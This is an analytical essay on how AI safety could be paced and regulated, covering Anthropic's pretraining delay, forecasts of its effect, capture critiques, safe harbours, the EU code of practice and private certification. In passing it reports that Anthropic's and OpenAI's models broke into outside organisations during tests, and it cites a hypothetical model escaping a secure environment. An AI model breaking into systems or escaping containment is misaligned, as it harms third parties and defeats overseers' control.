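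Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

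Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI progress, think it will change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The company is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much such periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

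A collective limit could do much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have auditors check the figures, and use no more than 15 per cent of that power to make models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
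| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15 per cent cap on computing from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid, AI-driven progress in AI research |

These estimates come from the same group but use different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. They also don't measure what a delay costs the company. A six-week delay could be expensive for Anthropic if customers switch to a rival's newer model, even if it barely changes when a dangerous model arrives.

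On the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reports. Such an agreement would need a way to deal with members that cheat. The chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a gas leak killed thousands in India. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. At the time, the programme did not penalise members that fell short.

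### Whether customers, insurers and investors reward care

A diligent developer could afford to wait alone if the market rewarded caution. Amodei argues that it partly does, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect on customers.

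In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that by staying in the lead, Anthropic encourages others to build powerful AI faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

Safety has often been hard to sell. Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 but gained no advantage over its competitors. Customers of a powerful AI model have even less reason to pay for precautions than car buyers did. Seat belts protect the person who pays for them, but much of the harm from the model would fall on people who never bought it, such as the organisations that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests.

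Investors may punish both a company that fails visibly and its competitors, so a careful developer could suffer for a careless rival's accident. In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders of drug and car companies lost far more after a recall than the recall itself cost, and that competitors' shareholders lost money too. But George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little sign of such losses.

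Insurers could reward careful developers with lower premiums. But in 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their business policies, and an insurer that excludes the risk can't offer a discount for reducing it. Some start-ups have begun to audit AI products and insure those that pass, but their policies mostly cover companies that use AI, not the worst harms a developer could cause.

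Anthropic's success is the most obvious evidence that a careful firm can succeed commercially. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the company as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock market listing on the way. Its reputation for safety clearly hasn't prevented this, but nobody has established whether customers choose it for that reputation or simply prefer its models.

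### A level field or a barrier

Critics of Anthropic attribute its call for binding rules to commercial self-interest. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He prefers product liability to a system of approvals, and in December he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would bend the rules to its own advantage. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its present rate, the company can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

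Sacks's advice is hard for a diligent firm to follow because the firm in the example loses €15 million by waiting alone. Liability could change that if it made the careless rival expect to pay for harm, but it would do the least to prevent the worst disasters, which could cost more than a developer owns.

Laufer and colleagues offer the innocent explanation that firms call for regulation because binding rules let them do something profitable that they couldn't trust each other to do voluntarily. But their game includes no potential newcomers to the market, so it can't show whether the same rules would keep them out.

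Some details of Amodei's proposal don't fit the capture theory well. A company seeking protection through regulation would want one weak national law that replaced state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants a federal minimum that mostly leaves states free to go further, and says compliance should not protect companies from liability. Anthropic has also accepted outside evaluators before any law required it to.

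The six-week delay is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost by it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a sham delay would probably provoke a whistleblower.

The wording of the rules would also affect who gains. Amodei's waiting period applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If that means greater than any existing model, the waiting period mainly restrains the leader and lets others catch up. If it means greater than the company's own previous model, everyone waits and the leader keeps its lead. OpenAI's limits would bind whichever company reached them first. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI, so such limits would benefit OpenAI commercially, whatever its leaders' motives.

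On balance, Anthropic's conduct fits a careful firm that wants its rivals held to the same standards somewhat better than a leading firm that wants a barrier to entry. The rules it favors could still become a barrier. Hosting evaluators and commissioning tests probably costs a small developer almost as much as a large one, and a law aimed at frontier companies would protect the existing ones unless it exempted smaller firms. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

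People who want much stronger rules also worry that vague ones invite capture. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises laws that would let a company proceed once it had convinced auditors that its model was safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a sound argument of this kind for a dangerous model, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects companies to continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A careless developer would benefit most, because approval would make it look the same as a diligent one. The AI Futures Project, which Westover also works on, prefers a cap on computing. This would be easier to check, although a company could still evade it by classing capabilities research as safety research.

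## Guidance, codes and safe harbours

A company can often learn more about what a vague duty requires before spending money to comply. Officials may publish their reading of the law, approve a code that shows one way to comply, or promise not to act against firms that follow a named method. The duty stays broad, and firms can usually still comply in other ways. These measures protect firms that invest early, but they also show every firm the point at which it can stop spending.

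| Device | What the firm does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's guidance | Follows the published reading of the law | A good prediction of what officials will do, but no protection in court |
| No-action letter | Describes a specific plan to officials | A statement that they do not intend to act against that plan |
| Code of practice | Signs the code and keeps its commitments | An accepted way to show compliance |
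| Technical standard with a presumption of conformity | Builds the product to the standard | Officials must treat the product as lawful unless they can show otherwise |
| Certification | Pays an outside body to check its work | A certificate, which may bring customers or legal protection |
| Credit for good faith | Shows that it tried to comply | A lower fine after a breach |

### Guidance and no-action letters

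Guidance can set a numerical threshold where a rule is vague. The EU AI Act does not specify how much a company can modify another developer's model before it takes on that developer's duties. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but officials will base their enforcement on them.

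In the worked example, guidance mainly affects the careless firm. Under full damages, if guidance reduces vagueness from σ = 1 to σ = 0.3, the diligent firm's care rises only from 1.32 to 1.37, while the careless firm's rises from 0.66 to 0.95 because its low level of care is less likely to turn out to be lawful. If penalties grow with the shortfall in care, the careless firm's care rises only from 0.58 to 0.66.

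A firm can describe a plan to its regulator and ask for a no-action letter, in which officials say that on those facts they do not intend to take enforcement action. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission have written such letters for decades. A diligent firm with an unusual idea has the most to gain from one, while a careless firm that hopes nobody will look has good reason not to ask, since asking means telling the regulator about its plan.

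In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave a no-action letter to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart agreed to share data on its lending and check for harm to consumers, in return for some assurance that the bureau would not use discrimination law against its model. The bureau issued a new letter in 2020. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to the model, but the bureau wanted to review them first, so Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter so that it could add them without waiting. An AI developer that updates its models every few weeks would have the same difficulty, because a letter about one version may not cover the next.

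### How high to set a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a stated course of conduct that protects any firm that follows it. Suppose a legislature adds a safe harbour to the vague requirement in the worked example, with σ = 1 and full damages. Any firm that takes a published level of care then owes nothing, and officials judge the others as before. The table gives each firm's level of care, with its expected bill in brackets.

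| Firm | Best care for society | No safe harbour | Safe harbour at 1.00 | Safe harbour at 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent (care costs 0.5) | 1.41 | 1.32 (0.94) | 1.00 (0.50) | 1.41 (0.71) |
| Careless because care is costly (care costs 2) | 0.71 | 0.66 (2.28) | 1.00 (2.00) | 0.66 (2.28) |
| Careless because it pays for only half the harm (care costs 1) | 1.00 | 0.66 (1.14) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.66 (1.14) |

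With the safe harbour at 1.00, all three firms set their care at 1.00. The diligent firm cuts its care by about a quarter, because spending more no longer gives it any more protection. The firm that pays for only half the harm raises its care by half, to the level that is best for society.

With the safe harbour at 1.41, the diligent firm chooses the level of care that is best for society and still saves a quarter of its bill. Both careless firms ignore it. A demanding safe harbour therefore rewards firms that were already careful. An easy one makes careless firms take more care but lets diligent ones do less. The diligent firm would accept any level up to about 1.9, so legislators can set a high standard for it. Offering both levels would fail, because the diligent firm would choose the easier one.

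A safe harbour can also bring investment forward. In the earlier example of a €10 million safety programme, firms expected to spend an average of €2.4 million redoing the work after new guidance. If officials promised to accept existing programmes until firms would replace them anyway, firms would avoid that cost, and even the careless firm that bears only a quarter of the harm would invest immediately.

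These results assume that the published level of care measures real safety. If firms can reach that level with documents alone, an easy safe harbour lowers diligent firms' care without making careless firms safer.

### What doctors do when the benchmark changes

Changes in American malpractice law have allowed researchers to test how legal benchmarks affect behaviour. A doctor is usually negligent if their treatment falls below customary care, but states have defined customary care differently. Some compared doctors with others in the same area and later switched to a national comparison. In 2013 Michael Frakes compared states that switched with states that did not, using several decades of hospital records. After a switch, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. Patients' health did not change measurably.

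In 2016, Frakes and Anupam Jena used these legal changes to study the quality of care. Quality seemed to improve where the new benchmark was stricter, and they found no sign that it fell where the new benchmark was looser. This is good evidence that a lower benchmark need not lead people who already exceed it to do worse. But doctors have strong professional norms and see the patients they might harm. A developer racing to release a model may be quicker to do less when the benchmark allows it.

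Most patients treated in American military hospitals can sue for malpractice, but service members on active duty cannot. In 2019 Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that patients who could not sue received hospital care that was about 5 per cent less intensive, and their results were not measurably worse. So some of the extra care that liability produces is probably wasted, and a safe harbour could remove it with little loss of safety.

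Safe harbours based on medical guidelines have had much less effect than changes in the benchmark. In the early 1990s Maine let doctors in a few specialties defend themselves by showing they had followed approved guidelines. Lawyers hardly ever used the defence, and the state's insurance regulator found no measurable effect on claims or premiums. In 2014 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and judged that such a safe harbour would have improved the doctor's outcome in only about 1 per cent. They thought guidelines could do more good by preventing injuries.

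A written guideline rarely covers exactly what went wrong. The same may be true of AI, because a lawsuit could well concern a danger that nobody had thought to list. A safe harbour that depends on a fixed set of tests would then give diligent developers little protection.

### Product standards in Europe

Since 1985 many EU product laws have set essential safety requirements in general terms, while European standards bodies write the detailed technical standards at the Commission's request. A product that meets a standard has a *presumption of conformity*, so officials must treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. The manufacturer can choose another method, but must then prove that its product is safe enough.

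A careless manufacturer therefore gets a list that it can't easily dispute. A diligent manufacturer with a better method has to pay for the evidence to support it, so it may use the ordinary method instead.

Magnetic toys show the danger of doing only what a standard requires. If a child swallows two strong magnets, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and perforate it. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys whose magnets could come loose. The European toy standard did not yet cover this hazard, so a toy could meet the standard and still be dangerous. In 2008 the Commission required warnings on magnetic toys until the standards body had revised the standard. The Commission could act quickly because the presumption that toys meeting the standard are safe can be rebutted, and the general duty to sell safe toys still applied.

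It is hard to measure how much safer this system has made European products, because each law applies across the whole EU and leaves no similar group of countries for comparison. Cases such as the magnets support keeping the vague duty in force as a backstop to the standard.

### Cybersecurity laws in American states

Ohio passed a safe harbour for cybersecurity in 2018. A business sued over a data breach has a defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A small firm can have a simpler programme than a large one. When a framework is revised, businesses have a year to conform to the new version, so the required level of security can rise without immediately penalising those that invested early.

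Other states have copied the idea, though the rewards vary. Utah's 2021 law offers a similar defence. Connecticut's law, from the same year, protects a business only from punitive damages, and Texas adopted that approach in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A business with this narrower protection still has to pay for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to do more than the framework requires.

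Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader bill in 2024 because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum. No published study seems to have tested whether other states' laws had that effect or made businesses more secure. Such a study would be difficult because many companies run one security programme for the whole country and do not report every breach.

The frameworks are also flexible, so a court may still have to decide whether a programme "reasonably" conformed. A diligent business could therefore spend heavily and still have to defend its choices at trial, while a careless one might buy a consultant's report and hope it is enough.

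### Credit when officials set a fine

Credit for good faith reduces a penalty without removing it. A 2021 American law requires federal health officials to consider whether a hospital or insurer had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months when they set penalties for data breaches. An organisation can therefore benefit from investing early, but not from buying a programme after the breach.

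Under the American sentencing guidelines for organisations, an effective compliance programme takes three points off a company's culpability score. For a company with the usual starting score of five, this cuts the recommended range of fines by 60 per cent. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of almost 5,000 organisations had received this reduction in 30 years, although Krawiec had feared that companies would earn leniency with programmes that were only for show. Many of the other organisations had no programme at all, and prosecutors may have decided not to charge companies with good programmes. Even so, these figures give managers little reason to expect credit at sentencing.

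### What the EU code of practice offers developers

The code of practice for general-purpose AI is the main device of this kind for frontier developers. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 people and organisations took part and sent in over 1,600 written submissions. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

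The safety chapter makes some of the Act's vague terms precise. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the chapter sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also commits developers to outside evaluation in most cases. But each developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office. The code therefore reduces uncertainty about procedure much more than uncertainty about how safe a model must be.

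This arrangement depends on regulators being better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it, which Schuett and colleagues assume when they recommend principles. If that assumption is wrong, a careless developer could choose loose criteria and still appear to comply.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) calls the code a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". For companies that sign, officials will focus on checking whether they keep the code's commitments. A company that signs only some chapters loses this benefit for the others. Unlike a technical standard, the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

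Companies that do not sign the code must report their safety measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. The code has therefore become a benchmark even for them. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Commission may also reduce a fine because of commitments made under the code, but the guidelines do not specify by how much. Suppose the reduction is 30 per cent and the fine would be €600 million. Signing is then worth €9 million on average to a developer that thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of such a fine, and €1.8 million to one that thinks the chance is 1 per cent. The reduction is therefore worth less to developers that think a fine is unlikely, whether because they are diligent and confident of complying or because they are careless and expect not to be investigated.

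For the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The guidelines also commit the Commission to consider that outside evaluators are still developing their methods, which protects a developer that hired evaluators early and received inconsistent results.

### Who signed, and what it has brought them

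The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to Euronews (2025). The list has since changed, and the European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that signed in full, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code as "overreach", TechInformed reports. No Chinese company is on either list.

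Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta still has to meet the Act's duties. Whether a company signs doesn't show how careful it is. A company that refuses might simply prefer its own methods, and signing shows especially little if the company makes no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

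A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content attracted many more signatures, from more than 180 organisations according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The numbers are not directly comparable because the labelling rules cover far more companies, but the duty is also relatively cheap and easy to check.

The two companies that the Commission is preparing to investigate formally, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the code in full. Stanciuc writes that officials wanted to know whether break-ins by the companies' models had affected any organisations based in the EU. The break-ins gave the Commission a specific reason to ask. It is unclear whether non-signatories have received more requests than signatories, as the guidelines suggested they might.

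This comparison will affect what other developers do. Lawfare argues that visibly heavier scrutiny of companies outside the code would give them an incentive to join. If Meta avoids such scrutiny, careless developers may conclude that they lose nothing by staying out, and diligent ones may question whether signing was worthwhile. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI says that the first three to six months of enforcement will probably set the tone for years.

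Signatories can influence how the code is interpreted through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it. A diligent developer could use the taskforce to persuade officials to expect more of everyone, while a careless one could argue for loose readings. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, which is a long time in AI. Between reviews, a developer could fall well behind best practice and still claim to follow the code's wording.

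### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much stronger safe harbour for American developers. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety requirements and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

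Ball's main argument is that lawsuits are unpredictable. Judges and juries without technical expertise would otherwise write the first requirements, one accident at a time, and victims would tend to sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. Ball also notes that a telephone company is not liable when a customer uses its lines for fraud. One objection is that a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor for misuse, so it has more control than a telephone company does.

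The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a secure environment and harms others, so the proposal would not have shielded OpenAI or Anthropic from lawsuits over their models' break-ins. He also offers weaker versions, in which a legislature could limit the protection to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage, or replace it with a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut in court.

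A diligent developer would probably join, because it could earn the certificate cheaply. A developer with few assets would gain less, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose in a lawsuit. Shavell's work on firms with few assets suggests that a voluntary scheme may therefore miss some of the careless developers that most need checking. Victims of misuse would also lose a source of compensation.

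Critics of private certification worry most that certifiers will compete to be lenient, since developers choose and pay them. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all the certifier's clients would then lose their protection, so each developer would have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

Suppose losing the protection would cost a developer €200 million, and a lax certifier has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its licence. Using the lax certifier then costs the developer an average of €10 million a year. If a strict certifier would cost a diligent developer €4 million more a year and a careless one €30 million more, only the diligent developer will choose the strict certifier. The careless developer would switch only if the annual chance of revocation rose above 15 per cent. The commission might also hesitate to revoke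 a licence if doing so would expose several of the country's leading AI companies to lawsuits at once.

Evidence from other industries supports the worry about leniency. In a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, Victor Bennett and colleagues found that garages facing more local competition passed more cars, and that customers tended to leave garages that failed their cars.

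Private certification of medical devices in Europe has had similar problems. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which PIP paid, approved its quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. In 2016 Thomas Hwang and colleagues studied 309 devices with European approval, about two-thirds of which also had American approval. Safety alerts and recalls affected 27 per cent of those that European certifiers approved first or that had no American approval, compared with 14 per cent of those that the American regulator approved first. The devices approved first in Europe may have been riskier or less thoroughly tested, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of private certifiers.

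A field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, points to a remedy. It covered audits of several hundred industrial plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

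Ball suggests rules to keep certifiers independent, such as limits on how many of their staff come from the industry, but developers would still choose their certifier. Assigning certifiers at random would remove that choice, but also much of the competition that Ball hopes will produce better methods of oversight. As a compromise, developers could choose their certifier while the government rechecks a random sample of each certifier's work. This would cost a diligent developer very little, and a careless one could no longer rely on finding a lenient certifier.

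### Rewards that do not stop at a pass mark

Governments can also subsidise safety. Arbel suggests tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified AI services. A credit of 10 per cent, for example, would let a certified developer charge more than an uncertified rival. But certification has a pass mark, so a developer that has reached it gets no further reward for improving.

Arbel also proposes prizes and a public ranking of developers, which would reward the leader for staying ahead. He argues that companies can't reliably fake this kind of prestige, but Meta entered a specially tuned model in Chatbot Arena, which suggests they can. A government ranking would therefore also need unpublished tests of the models that developers actually sell.
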